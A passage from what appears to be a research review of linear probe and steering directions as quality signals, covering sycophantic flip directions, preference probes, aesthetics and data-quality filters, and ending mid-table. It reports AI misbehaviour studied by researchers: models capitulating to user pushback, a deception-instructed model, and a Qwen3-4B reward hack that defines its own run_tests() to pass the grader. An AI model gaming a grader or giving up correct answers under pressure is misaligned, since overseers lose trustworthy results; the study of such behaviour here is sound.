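Aamir and Bin Adil used matched questions, on which the same model flipped under one kind of pushback and held under another, because comparing all flips with all holds could produce a direction that only separates hard questions from easy ones. They recorded the activation just before the model's second answer, took the difference between the flip and hold means within each question, and averaged these differences across questions. They scored each question with a direction fitted on the other questions. They also shuffled the flip and hold labels within each question 20 times to see what chance alone would produce.

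The passing criteria were set before any data was collected. A direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70 and had to beat the average result from shuffled labels by two standard deviations. The table shows the result at each model's best layer.

| Model | Matched questions | AUROC | Threshold from shuffled labels | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 17 | 0.678 | 0.686 | fail |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61 | 0.632 | 0.580 | fail |
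| Qwen2.5 3B | 66 | 0.617 | 0.572 | fail |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75 | 0.778 | 0.574 | pass |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61 | 0.720 | 0.618 | pass |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 84 | 0.569 | 0.559 | fail |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84 | 0.655 | 0.603 | fail |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 | 0.710 | 0.602 | pass |

Seven of the eight directions beat their shuffled threshold, but only three reached 0.70. Results from the smallest models show that statistical significance is a poor measure of a direction's strength. Llama 1B's direction was significant at 0.569, while Qwen 0.5B's was not significant at 0.678 because only 17 questions were available to test it. The same procedure perfectly separated conversations with pushback from those without it in all eight models, so a broken method doesn't seem to explain the failures.

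To find out whether the models use these directions, Aamir and Bin Adil ablated them at every layer in three models and tested the models on held-out questions.

| Model | AUROC | Flip rate before | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

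In Qwen 7B, ablation removed about a quarter of the flips. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the margin by which a direction clears the gate predicts whether removing it will change behaviour, but they say they wouldn't generalise a specific number from three models.

I would make an even weaker claim, because the changes in the table don't follow the AUROC. The direction with the middle AUROC had the smallest effect, with flips rising slightly. Llama 8B's interval excludes a cut of 4.8 points, so its direction probably matters less than Qwen 7B's. Aamir and Bin Adil say that ablating Qwen 1.5B's direction "moves nothing", but its interval doesn't exclude a cut of that size, so the effect could be as large as the one in Qwen 7B. Qwen 14B passed the gate and would have been a useful fourth case, but they postponed that ablation to save money. The evidence for the pattern is therefore limited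 to Qwen 7B, the only model with a clear effect.

The direction could also partly measure which type of pushback the user chose, because each type was used only once per question, so a flip and a hold on the same question always followed different types. In Qwen 7B, 57% of the attention heads in the first layer scored above their own shuffled thresholds, although that layer is too early in processing to reflect a coming capitulation. As a check, Aamir and Bin Adil fitted a separate direction within each type of pushback. These directions had cosines of 0.28 to 0.81 with the main one, so the type of pushback is probably not the whole explanation.

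### Predicting what people prefer

Single directions predict preference only modestly. Preference is a much broader target than capitulation, which a grader can recognise fairly easily. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) used PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets in which people from several countries chose between answers. The activations came from a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters. Its developers had already trained it to predict preferences, which should make the task easier. The table shows the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher.

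| Direction | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.591 | 0.638 |
| The reward model's own final layer | 0.590 | 0.636 |
| Logistic regression | 0.576 | 0.649 |
| Population direction | 0.633 | 0.705 |

The difference-of-means direction gets 41% of the 15,754 PRISM test pairs wrong, although its accuracy would be about 23 standard errors above chance if the pairs were independent. Under the normal model above, its accuracies on the two datasets would correspond to best-of-16 gains of about 0.5 and 0.7 standard deviations. Those gains could be underestimates, because people choose inconsistently and no score can predict an inconsistent choice.

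The population direction comes from a model that represents each person's preferences as a shared set plus individual deviations. Eldagla and colleagues fitted both parts together and then dropped the deviations, which left a single direction. Their better fitting method produced a better direction from the same activations, so 0.59 and 0.64 are not the limit of what one direction can do.

Accounting for differences in individual taste didn't reduce the remaining errors. Dropping the individual deviations changed accuracy on Community Alignment by less than a tenth of a percentage point. To check that the method could detect such differences, Eldagla and colleagues planted artificial ones in the PRISM activations, and accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.83. Real differences could still be weaker than the planted ones, or take a form that the method can't fit.

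The study also shows that two different vectors can give nearly the same scores. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted the population direction separately on two halves of the users, the cosine between the resulting vectors was only 0.37. Yet their scores had a correlation of 0.92, and each vector predicted choices about equally well. This is possible because activations vary much less along some directions than others, and two vectors can differ greatly along those directions without changing the scores much. Researchers should therefore check whether two directions measure the same thing by comparing their scores on the inputs that matter.

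The PRISM direction was less accurate on a different population. It predicted only 59.8% of the choices in Community Alignment, fewer than the reward model's final layer did.

Directions for named concepts can also change depending on which language model wrote the examples used to find them. Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write contrasting examples of six concepts from identical prompts. The cosine between the two resulting directions averaged 0.67 across the concepts but was −0.25 for repetition, although the examples from both models looked correct. A cosine of 0.67 might be harmless, for the reason just given, but a negative one is less likely to be.

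"Preference" also combines several properties, and reward models represent some of them better than others. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) introduced the benchmark MRMBench in *Probing Preference Representations*. It covers six of these properties: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They froze each reward model and trained a linear classifier on its final activation to predict human labels for each property. In the easier version, with two labels per property, accuracy on helpfulness ranged from 60% to 75% across 16 models.

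No model did well on everything. GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, which had the best average, ranked first on harmlessness (90.9%) but seventh on coherence (69.9%). Its average was 79.6%, only about four points above a baseline built on the same underlying model.

These accuracies are hard to interpret without knowing how common each label is. Five of the 16 models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which suggests that their classifiers gave every answer the more common label. If so, a classifier can reach 90.9% without detecting complexity at all. An AUROC would have shown this, because a constant score gets 0.5 however unbalanced the labels are.

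Wang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's accuracy on MRMBench predicts how well a policy trained with it performs. They built ten reward models from two base models and five amounts of preference data, then trained a policy on each. For all six properties, the correlation between the reward model's accuracy and the policy's win rate was above 0.8. This is encouraging, but more preference data could have improved accuracy and win rate independently. The policies were trained on the reward models' ordinary scores, so the result doesn't show that a policy could safely be trained on one of the six classifiers.

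### Separation and steering

Steering works well for some behaviours and badly for others, and measurements of the activations partly predict which. Braun built difference-of-means directions for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 250 pairs of examples for each. The average cosine between each pair's difference and the overall direction predicted how well steering would work on new prompts, and so did d′, the separation between the two classes along that direction. Where the classes separated cleanly, steering had larger effects and pushed fewer examples the wrong way.

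Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² / (tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₀)

which divides the squared distance between the class averages by the total variance within the two classes. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76, where steerability means how fast the model's preference for the target answer grows as the steering gets stronger. The correlation was still 0.74 after they controlled for differences between datasets, and 0.74 after they controlled for layer.

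Braun and Bhattarai and Alhanai compared different properties, while Sadeghi and Becker compared different directions for the same property and found that the best direction for reading it is almost never the best for steering it. These findings can both hold, because a property with well-separated classes can be easier both to read and to steer even if the best directions for reading and steering differ.

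Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that separation predicts steering because it reflects how closely the fitted direction matches the true one. They built artificial activations with a known true direction, and the rank correlation between SNR and the quality of the match was 0.91. But only the true feature differed systematically between the classes in those data, so nothing could confound it. In real data, other features can differ too, and the two groups in the worked example separated perfectly mostly because of length. Bhattarai and Alhanai also stress that their results are correlations and that they measured steering only on multiple-choice questions.

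Even when steering works, it can be hard to tell which feature caused the effect. *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoder features, reports that the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with the model's refusal direction as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features. Some features may therefore appear to control refusal only because they lie close to others that do.

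### Testing a direction for difficulty

In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) found a direction that predicts problem difficulty, and then looked for signs that it matters. They estimated difficulty from the success rates of 32 models. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length, a linear probe explained about 22% of the variance in the difficulty of programming problems.

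One study sought to explain the path that activations take as a model reasons. It measured the path's directness, which is the straight-line distance from start to finish divided by the length of the path. Harder programming problems produced more direct paths after correction for the number of tokens, with a rank correlation of about 0.48 at one middle layer.

Removing the difficulty direction from the recorded activations changed the correlation by at most 0.02%, no more than one would expect from removing one of 100 random directions. Removing three directions in succession, until a probe could explain only about 1% of the variance in difficulty, lowered the correlation from 0.4829 to 0.4828.

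These results are weaker evidence than they appear to be about whether the model uses the direction. Gjølbye and colleagues edited recordings, so the model never had to work without the information. An activation in this model also has 3,584 dimensions, and deleting any one of them usually changes the shape of a path very little, as the comparison with random directions shows.

Steering is the more informative test because it changes what the model does next. Gjølbye and colleagues steered the model while it reasoned, at nine strengths from −3 to +3 standard deviations, along the difficulty direction, a direction perpendicular to it, and a random direction. The correlation did not change steadily with steering strength along any of the three. Average reasoning length stayed between about 38,000 and 41,000 tokens, although it should have changed if the model used the difficulty direction to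 set the length of its reasoning.

The measurement of path shape was much noisier. At a strength of zero, all three conditions are the same unmodified model, yet the correlations were 0.53, 0.37 and 0.32, so only a large effect would have stood out. The steering test also covered only one model and one kind of problem, and it did not measure whether the answers were right. It is good evidence against a strong effect on the length of reasoning, but weak evidence about anything else.

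A random direction is also an easy control to beat, because it usually doesn't represent anything in particular. A *placebo direction*, fitted the same way on an unrelated contrast, is harder to beat. Here the difficulty direction didn't beat even the random one.

### Must a valid measure be one the model uses?

A direction can be a valid quality signal without driving the model's behaviour. For example, a score for whether a program works is valid if it tracks whether the program works, whatever the model does with that information. Probes are appealing partly because they can recover information the model leaves out of its answers, so requiring every direction to drive behaviour would rule out some of the most useful ones.

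If the target is instead a state of the model itself, such as a belief or an intention to deceive, evidence that the model uses the direction is part of the evidence that the probe measures the right thing, because a state that never affects what the model writes is hardly a belief.

A good probe may also differ from the direction the model uses for a mathematical reason. Suppose one entry of an activation holds quality plus some interference, and another holds only the interference. Subtracting the second entry from the first recovers quality exactly, so the best probe has the direction (1,−1)/√2, which weights both entries equally in size. But good and bad answers differ only along (1,0), so steering along the probe would also disturb the second entry.

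Sadeghi and Becker describe the probe as a filter and the difference between the classes as a pattern. For the fully corrected direction w, they show that

Σₕw ∝ μ₁ − μ₀

where Σₕ is the covariance of all the activations together. Multiplying the filter by the covariance turns it back into the pattern. A researcher who wants to know what a probe's score goes along with should therefore look at the pattern, since a large weight may only be there to cancel something.

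Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar split inside a real probe. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and studied a truth-detection probe built by other researchers. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into 16,384 features, then ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only two features were in the top 16 of both lists.

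Tiwari and colleagues next deleted groups of features and counted how often the answer changed. Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of answers, and deleting 54 changed 27%. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, still more than the 1% for random features. The probe-only features moved the probe's score about five times as far as the shared ones did, so the features that contributed most to the score were not the ones that mattered most to the answer. When the features were chosen on half the data and tested on the other half, the gap shrank to 12% for shared features against 8.5% for probe-only ones.

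Causal evidence is still useful when the target is a property of the text, because it can help expose a confound. If steering along a "correctness" direction makes answers longer but no more accurate, the direction probably measures length. Reading and steering together make a stricter test than either alone, as *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues, but a confounded direction like the one in the worked example can pass both. A more direct test is to change the target while holding the suspected confound fixed, for example by correcting an answer without changing its length, and check whether the score changes accordingly.

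A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the model may hold the same information along other directions or the test may have little room to show an effect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a model that gave a rival no truthful answers after training, although a direction in its representations still recovered the truth perfectly. Small amounts of steering along that direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 attempts. Since the rate started at zero, the test could have detected an increase in truthfulness but not a decrease.

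Whether the model uses a direction may matter more when the training reward comes from a probe on the policy's own activations. Training can shift those activations without changing the text. If later layers depend on the direction, such a shift is more likely to change the text, and other parts of the reward can then penalise the change.

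## What the labels teach the direction

The third premise concerns whether the labels represent the target. A direction can be strong, and the model can use it, even if they don't. If the labels are ratings, a probe reproduces the raters' taste, including any habits they share. If the labels only record which collection each example came from, the probe picks up any difference between the collections. Developers have used simple classifiers on embeddings (single vectors that a network computes for whole images or documents) to score the quality of billions of images and trillions of tokens of text. Researchers have since examined what those scores measure.

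### From a linear regression to a training filter

RiversHaveWings (2021), a programmer posting on Twitter, fitted a linear regression from CLIP's image embeddings to the average ratings in AVA, a dataset of about 250,000 photographs from an online competition site. The regression's weights gave a direction in CLIP's space, and moving a generated image along it could increase what the programmer called "aestheticness".

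LAION, a non-profit that builds open datasets, turned the idea into a filter. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes two versions of the organization's aesthetics predictor. The first was a linear model fitted to 5,000 ratings of AI-generated images, or 4,000 according to LAION's project page. For the second, Schuhmann, LAION's founder, added AVA, more ratings of AI-generated images, and a set of rated logos. He also tried networks with ReLU functions, which let a model fit curved relationships. Some predicted the ratings slightly better than the linear model, but he chose the linear model because its ranking of images looked best to him. His taste, as well as the raters', therefore influenced the score.

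People often call the second version a multi-layer perceptron, a kind of network that is usually non-linear. It does have five layers, but IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch* shows every ReLU between them switched off. Five linear steps in a row collapse into one:

W₅(W₄(W₃(W₂(W₁x + c₁) + c₂) + c₃) + c₄) + c₅ = w·x + c

The code also scales the CLIP embedding x to length one, so the predictor ranks images only by their cosine with a single direction, w. Both released predictors are linear, but some files in circulation are not. For example, the copy of the repository that camenduru uploaded, in *improved-aesthetic-predictor*, includes a ReLU version alongside the linear one.

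LAION scored 2.37 billion images with English captions. About 600 million, or a quarter, scored 5 or higher, and 625,000 scored 6.5 or higher. Versions 1-2 to 1-4 of the image generator Stable Diffusion were trained on images scoring above 5, according to Hugging Face's model card. Developers still use the predictor. *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025) averages its scores for the first, middle and last frames of each training video, and *BlendFusion* (2026) offers it as an optional filter for synthetic images. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) uses it as a training objective.

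### What the aesthetics predictor scores highly

In *The Algorithmic Gaze*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the second version on three datasets: the 1.2 billion LAION images that scored at least 4.5, 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, and 81,444 artworks from the online encyclopedia WikiArt. They compared images scoring above and below 6.5, a common cut-off for "high quality".

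The WikiArt results show the clearest pattern. The first five rows of the table are subjects, and the last three are styles.

| Kind of art | Median score | Scored 6.5 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 5.97 | 539 of 4,602 (11.7%) |
| Portraits | 5.90 | 693 of 14,112 (4.9%) |
| Landscapes | 5.87 | 505 of 13,358 (3.8%) |
| Illustrations | 5.36 | 11 of 1,902 (0.6%) |
| Abstract paintings | 4.94 | 0 of 4,968 |
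| Realism | 5.87 | 634 of 10,733 (5.9%) |
| Cubism | 5.50 | 12 of 2,235 (0.5%) |
| Pop art | 5.05 | 2 of 1,483 (0.1%) |

Two French painters, Edouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, may account for much of the figure for cityscapes. Of their 384 works, 376 scored 6.5 or higher. If WikiArt classes all of those works as cityscapes, only 3.9% of cityscapes by other painters scored that high, about the same as for landscapes.

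Which paintings the filter removes also depends on the cut-off. At 5, the level used for Stable Diffusion, it would drop just over half of the abstract paintings but keep more than half of the cubist ones.

Only 177 of the museum's images scored 6.5 or higher. They included 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. None came from the museum's Islamic, Egyptian or ancient West Asian departments, or from its department for Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. Taylor and colleagues call this an "imperial gaze", meaning that the predictor's scores reflect white, western tastes.

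The museum data can't separate culture from medium, though. Many of those departments hold mainly objects, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor may simply score flat, figurative pictures higher. Greek and Roman art had the lowest median of any department, 4.295, although a purely western taste should have favoured it. A comparison of paintings from different cultures would be a better test.

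Taylor and colleagues counted words in the captions of LAION images. Captions that mentioned women, Hindus, Buddhists or Christians appeared more often than chance among images scoring 6.5 or higher, while captions that mentioned men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims appeared less often. These counts show whose pictures a strict filter would keep, which matters whatever the cause, but they are weaker evidence that the predictor responds to the people themselves. If captions mention women more often in professional portraits, for example, a higher score for professional portraits would produce the same pattern. African and Asian people were also over-represented compared with Europeans, but Taylor and colleagues note that captions seldom mention that someone is white.

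### Whose ratings they were

The predictor's training data came from three groups of raters.

| Dataset | Images | Ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | 210 | Members of an English-language photography contest site, 2002–2012 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts, rating AI-generated images |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 1.5 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

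The fifty most active raters gave 87.4% of the ratings in the second dataset. According to the dataset's documentation, they tend to prefer fantasy and "nerdy" subjects, and most of them probably live in the United States and Europe.

The labels also measure different things. The AI enthusiasts rated how good an image was in itself, while the photographers voted on how well it suited a contest's theme as well as how good it was. Photographs in contests with unhappy themes, such as fear, tended to get lower scores. A regression on the raw averages could therefore learn to give a low score to a frightening photograph that won its contest. Averaging also hides disagreement, and AVA's creators found that voters disagreed most about unconventional photographs.

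Taylor and colleagues suggest that the many photographs in the training data may explain the high scores for realistic art. This is plausible, but CLIP may also contribute. If its embeddings represent realistic scenes in more detail than abstract ones, a regression might give realistic art higher scores even with different raters. Fitting a new direction to other people's ratings of the same images, using the same embeddings, would show how much the raters matter.

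Researchers also disagree about what the direction responds to. Taylor and colleagues think "photorealism" describes it better than "aesthetics". *ContentV* (2025), a report on a video generator, describes a strong preference for high colour contrast. *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) finds that the predictor overrates anime, casual snapshots and AI-generated images. Overrating anime seems to conflict with a preference for photorealism, but the evidence on anime comes from a small set of chosen pictures, and the audit mostly compared paintings. All three descriptions could be partly right. For example, a direction fitted to photographers' and AI enthusiasts' ratings together could favour both realistic paintings and anime over abstract art.

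### Learning quality from where a document came from

Text filters often use no raters. In *classifier-based quality filtering*, a developer trains a classifier to distinguish a small trusted collection from ordinary web text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's use in training GPT-3, Llama and PaLM, and tests a standard version of it.

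1. Choose a trusted set and a web crawl. One of their trusted sets was OpenOrca, about three million AI-written answers to instructions. The crawl, RedPajama-V2, has 32 trillion tokens.
2. Turn each document into an embedding, in this case a vector of 384 numbers.
3. Take equal numbers of documents from the two sources, label the trusted ones 1 and the web ones 0, and fit a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.
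4. Use the regression to score web documents. The score, between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that a document came from the trusted set.
5. Find the cut-off that keeps the top k% of web documents, and train the language model on those.

The score depends on a single direction, like the aesthetics predictor's, but nobody judges the quality of individual documents. All trusted documents count as good and all web documents count as bad, regardless of their quality.

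The direction can therefore pick up any difference between the two sources. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than RedPajama's, and the classifier learned to give short documents higher scores. This bias disappeared only when Nait Saada and colleagues chose web documents of matching length. The report's earlier example had the same problem with long answers.

### Better benchmarks, worse imitation

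Nait Saada and colleagues tested the common assumption that this kind of filter works by finding web text that resembles the trusted set. They trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections. As the filter got stricter, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose, but the models' prediction error on the trusted set usually fell at first and then rose. If the selected text had come to resemble the trusted set more closely, that error should have kept falling. With OpenOrca or KnowledgePile as the trusted set, models trained on the strictest selections could predict it worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text.

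The explanation lies in what the classifier estimates. Let p(x) be how common a document x is in the trusted set, and q(x) how common it is on the web. With equal numbers of training examples, an ideal classifier gives the score

s(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The score depends only on the ratio p(x)/q(x). Suppose one kind of document makes up 10% of the trusted set and 5% of the web, while another makes up 1% of the trusted set and 0.1% of the web. The ratios are 2 and 10, so the scores are 0.67 and 0.91. A strict filter would keep only the second kind, although the first is ten times as common in the trusted set. A model trained on the filtered data would rarely see the first kind and would predict it badly.

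Nait Saada and colleagues argue that this helps on benchmarks because the trusted set contains some poor documents, which are more likely to resemble ordinary web text. Favouring documents that are rare on the web therefore removes the worst of the trusted set along with the worst of the crawl. To test this, they divided KnowledgePile into ten groups by score. As the filter got stricter, models became steadily better at predicting the highest-scoring group and much worse at predicting the lowest. The higher-scoring groups also tended to lie closer to ARC-Easy in the embedding space.

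Importance sampling was also tested. It chooses web text to match the trusted set as a whole, including its ordinary parts. With OpenOrca as the trusted set, models trained on its selections predicted OpenOrca better than models trained on the classifier's selections, but scored lower on the benchmark. With ARC-Easy itself as the trusted set, importance sampling did well on both measures, so matching a collection closely helps most when the collection is the task itself.

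Nait Saada and colleagues also claim that filtered text can beat the trusted set even when the trusted set is large. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the crawl and treated that selection as a new trusted set. A model trained on it reached 50.1% accuracy. They then trained a classifier on the new set and used it to select the top 1% of the crawl. A model trained on that 1% reached 53.8%. But the new trusted set was itself loosely filtered web text, so the experiment mostly compares a loose filter with a strict one. It isn't strong evidence that filtered web text beats carefully curated text.

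### Educational value or Wikipedia style

Other text filters learn from a language model's ratings. For the FineWeb-Edu dataset, a Llama model rated web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a much smaller model learned to predict those ratings. Developers still use this method. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German language model, fits a linear regression from text embeddings to a language model's ratings.

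In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested whether such scores respond to content or style. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep every fact, add nothing and stay within 10% of the original length. They scored both versions with three educational filters.

| Filter | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Low-scoring documents raised past a cut-off of 3 |
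|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |

Rewriting raised the average FineWeb-Edu score in all 26 subject areas tested. A review of a chocolate-flavoured tea went from 0.52 to 2.76 after the rewrite gave it a heading and changed "I" to "the user". A casual post inviting readers to reply with a haiku went from −0.04 to 1.79. A computer science lesson that already scored 4.17 barely changed.

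This is a stronger test than a correlation, because the rewriting changed style, the suspected confound, while holding the content roughly fixed. A tidier page still deserves a somewhat higher score, because the instructions for rating educational value mention coherence and organisation. Extra points for tidiness may be reasonable for a badly organised lesson, but they are hard to defend for a tea review. If people rated the educational value of both versions without knowing which was which, their ratings would show how much of the rise was deserved.

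Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also had three people rate each of 100 documents using the same instructions as the Llama model. The human scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama's. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz conclude that the labels are much of the problem.

The sampling method makes the size of the gap uncertain. The documents were drawn evenly across Llama's ratings from those whose scores had changed most after rewriting. High ratings are rare on the web, so an even sample contains unusually many of them, and some will be high by mistake. New raters would probably score those documents lower even if Llama had no general tendency to overrate.

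### A filter can be useful without measuring quality

A developer might care only whether the filter produces better models. Removing spam, broken pages and gibberish is valuable even if the score mostly tracks style. Nait Saada and colleagues similarly recommend using filters to remove bad data, not to select a small "golden" subset.

The reply is good, but accepting it means giving up the third premise. If we trust a filter because it improves benchmark results, the evidence applies to those benchmarks and the cut-offs tested. It doesn't show that a document scoring 0.9 is better than one scoring 0.7. A filter can work by recognising the worst documents, but best-of-n and reinforcement learning depend on how the best outputs are ranked.

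Nait Saada and colleagues tested that order directly. They count one set of documents as cleaner than another if a model trained on the first predicts the second *better* than a model trained on the second itself. This can happen because noisy text is harder to learn from. When they scrambled the words in a growing share of documents, the sets fell into a nearly complete order from clean to dirty. Sets grouped by OpenOrca score did not. Those with middling scores were cleaner than the bottom 30%, as expected, but also cleaner than the top 5%, possibly because they were more diverse.

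A filter's usefulness also needs testing, because even a sensible filter can make a model worse. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes an extra filter for image training data, based on properties such as brightness and aspect ratio, that kept 43% of about 1.2 billion records. The resulting model did worse on three of four benchmarks and about the same on the fourth. Its score for rendering text in images fell from 0.52 to 0.12, so the developers dropped the filter. Schuhmann's account of the LAION predictor includes no such comparison. According to the Stable Diffusion model card, later versions did better because they were trained longer, so their results don't show that the aesthetic filter helped.

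### Better labels or more than one score

Better labels can help a lot. *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* describes a new aesthetic model trained on comparisons between pairs of images. On 1,000 images that people with backgrounds in art, design and photography had ranked, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the human rankings, compared with 0.29 for the LAION predictor. But labels are not the only difference between the two. The new model has 8 billion parameters, while LAION's uses a single direction, and the new model's developers collected its training and test labels in the same way. Raters also had to pass a test of aesthetic judgment, which makes the labels more consistent partly by excluding people with different taste.

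Clearer instructions also help, but may not remove a bias that labelers share. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank faces that they believed were all AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Even among the real photographs, people tended to rank the faces they found more attractive higher. The effect was smaller, but still present, when people were asked to judge image quality instead of aesthetic preference.

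Mannering and colleagues then looked for the same bias in five reward models trained on human preferences. They edited 40 features of 100 faces, one at a time. In four of the models, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score, at 0.49 to 0.68. In the fifth, whose raters had instructions about fidelity instead of personal taste, it ranked fourth, at 0.30. The LAION predictor showed no clear pattern. Schuhmann trained it on ratings of how much people liked each image, although Mannering and colleagues use it as a control without training on human preferences. Its result therefore shows that human ratings don't always produce this bias.

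Better labels can reduce errors like these, but they can't settle a disagreement about what "quality" should include. Suppose someone asks how often leap years occur. One response says "every four years". Another explains that years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for century years that aren't divisible by 400. The first is clearer, but it is wrong about 1900 and 2100. Give the first response 7 out of 10 for accuracy and 10 for clarity, and the second 10 for accuracy and 6 for clarity. With weights a for accuracy and c for clarity, the second response wins if

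10a + 6c > 7a + 10c

which means that a must be more than 4/3 of c. A programmer writing calendar software would want a high weight on accuracy, while a young child might be better served by the short answer. Both could agree perfectly on how accurate and how clear each response is, and still prefer different ones.

A single score can always rank the two responses, but only by fixing how much accuracy counts relative to clarity. If the labels come from people with different purposes, the direction reflects some compromise between their weightings, and collecting more labels only estimates that compromise more precisely. The problem mostly disappears for very bad responses, because a garbled, false answer ranks low under any weighting. This may be one reason why single scores work better for filtering out very bad answers than for choosing between good ones.

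One reply to this argument is that people may mostly agree on the exchange rate. In the preference data that Eldagla and colleagues studied, allowing for individual taste hardly improved predictions. But the leap-year example doesn't require people to have different tastes, since the same person might want the short answer in conversation and the full rule at work.

The stronger reply is that a language model's activation depends on the question as well as the answer, so one direction could represent how well the answer suits the request, weighing qualities differently each time. This is possible, but it requires labels that reflect each request and a model that represents the result along one direction. An aesthetic score computed from the image alone can't adjust its weighting to the request.

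A reward model that reads the prompt can still score images lower for following it. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing against universal standards of beauty for image models, tested one such model, HPSv3. When prompts asked for a deliberately rough or unattractive style, HPSv3 gave professional photographs in that style lower scores than clean images that ignored the request.

Another option is to score each property separately and leave the trade-off to the user. Taylor and colleagues recommend descriptive measures, such as a score for photorealism, instead of one for how good an image is. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes training an image generator on pictures with separate scores for aesthetics, image quality, structural richness and how well they match the prompt. Its developers first discard pictures with missing or illegible text, then those scoring below 60 out of 100 for matching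 the prompt, and then keep the top 70% for aesthetics. A high aesthetic score therefore can't make up for a poor match to the prompt. The separate scores can still inherit biases from their labels, which here come from another AI model. But it is easier to check whether a picture matches its prompt than whether it is good.

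## Directions that are not specific to quality

The fourth premise is that the direction responds to the target and not to a confound. A direction is *specific* to quality if its score rises with quality, stays the same when only other properties change, and outperforms directions fitted in the same way on unrelated contrasts. The direction in the worked example isn't specific, because it responds to length twice as strongly as to correctness.

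Comparison with unrelated contrasts matters because nobody can list and control for every property that might affect a score. A placebo direction, fitted for example on sentences about cats and dogs, shows how much of a result would appear with any direction built from real text. A random direction can't show this, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions its cosine with any particular direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. The difference between two sets of real activations, however, lies mostly along directions in which activations vary a lot, and these could reflect tone, authorship or whatever the model's latest training emphasised.

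### Vampires and werewolves

A small 2026 experiment on *reward hacking* included a placebo. Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. A researcher trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems with a loophole. The grader called a function named `run_tests()`, and the model could pass by defining its own version of that function in its answer.

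The researcher tried to keep the hacks out of the finished model with *gradient routing*. The model trains with two small adapters. If an answer looks like a hack, the update goes to one adapter, which the developer deletes before deployment. The researcher identified hacks using a difference of means from about 20 pairs of hacked and honest solutions.

Without routing, the finished model hacked at a rate of 0.323 on held-out problems. Routing with either the hacking direction or a direction fitted to contrast vampires with werewolves reduced the rate to 0.000. Routing with a random direction reduced it to 0.094.

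The cause was a shortcut in the training setup. To save time, the researcher had inserted about four ready-made hacks into every batch of roughly 32 answers for the first 30 steps, but no ready-made honest solutions, so every honest answer was the model's own writing. A direction therefore only had to separate inserted text from the model's own text, and even a direction built from a contrast between two kinds of monster could do that.

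If the researcher had tried only the random direction as a control, the hacking direction would have looked specific. But that comparison was weak because each evaluation used only 32 prompts. A rate of 0.094 is about three hacks, and a gap of three could easily be chance. The random direction was also the only one of the three outside the subspace in which the adapters worked.

The researcher then removed the confound by letting the model write all the answers itself, and tested how well each direction picked out hacks. The score was F₀.₅, which combines precision P (the share of flagged answers that really are hacks) with recall R (the share of hacks that get flagged), and gives precision more weight:

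F₀.₅ = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

The table gives the results at four places in the model. A perfect classifier scores 1. The examples came from the researcher (authored), from the model (self-generated), or from the vampire contrast (placebo). The last row gives the results for a direction fitted on the true labels of the model's answers.

| Examples used | Residual stream | Weight gradients | Adapter's input subspace | Adapter's output |
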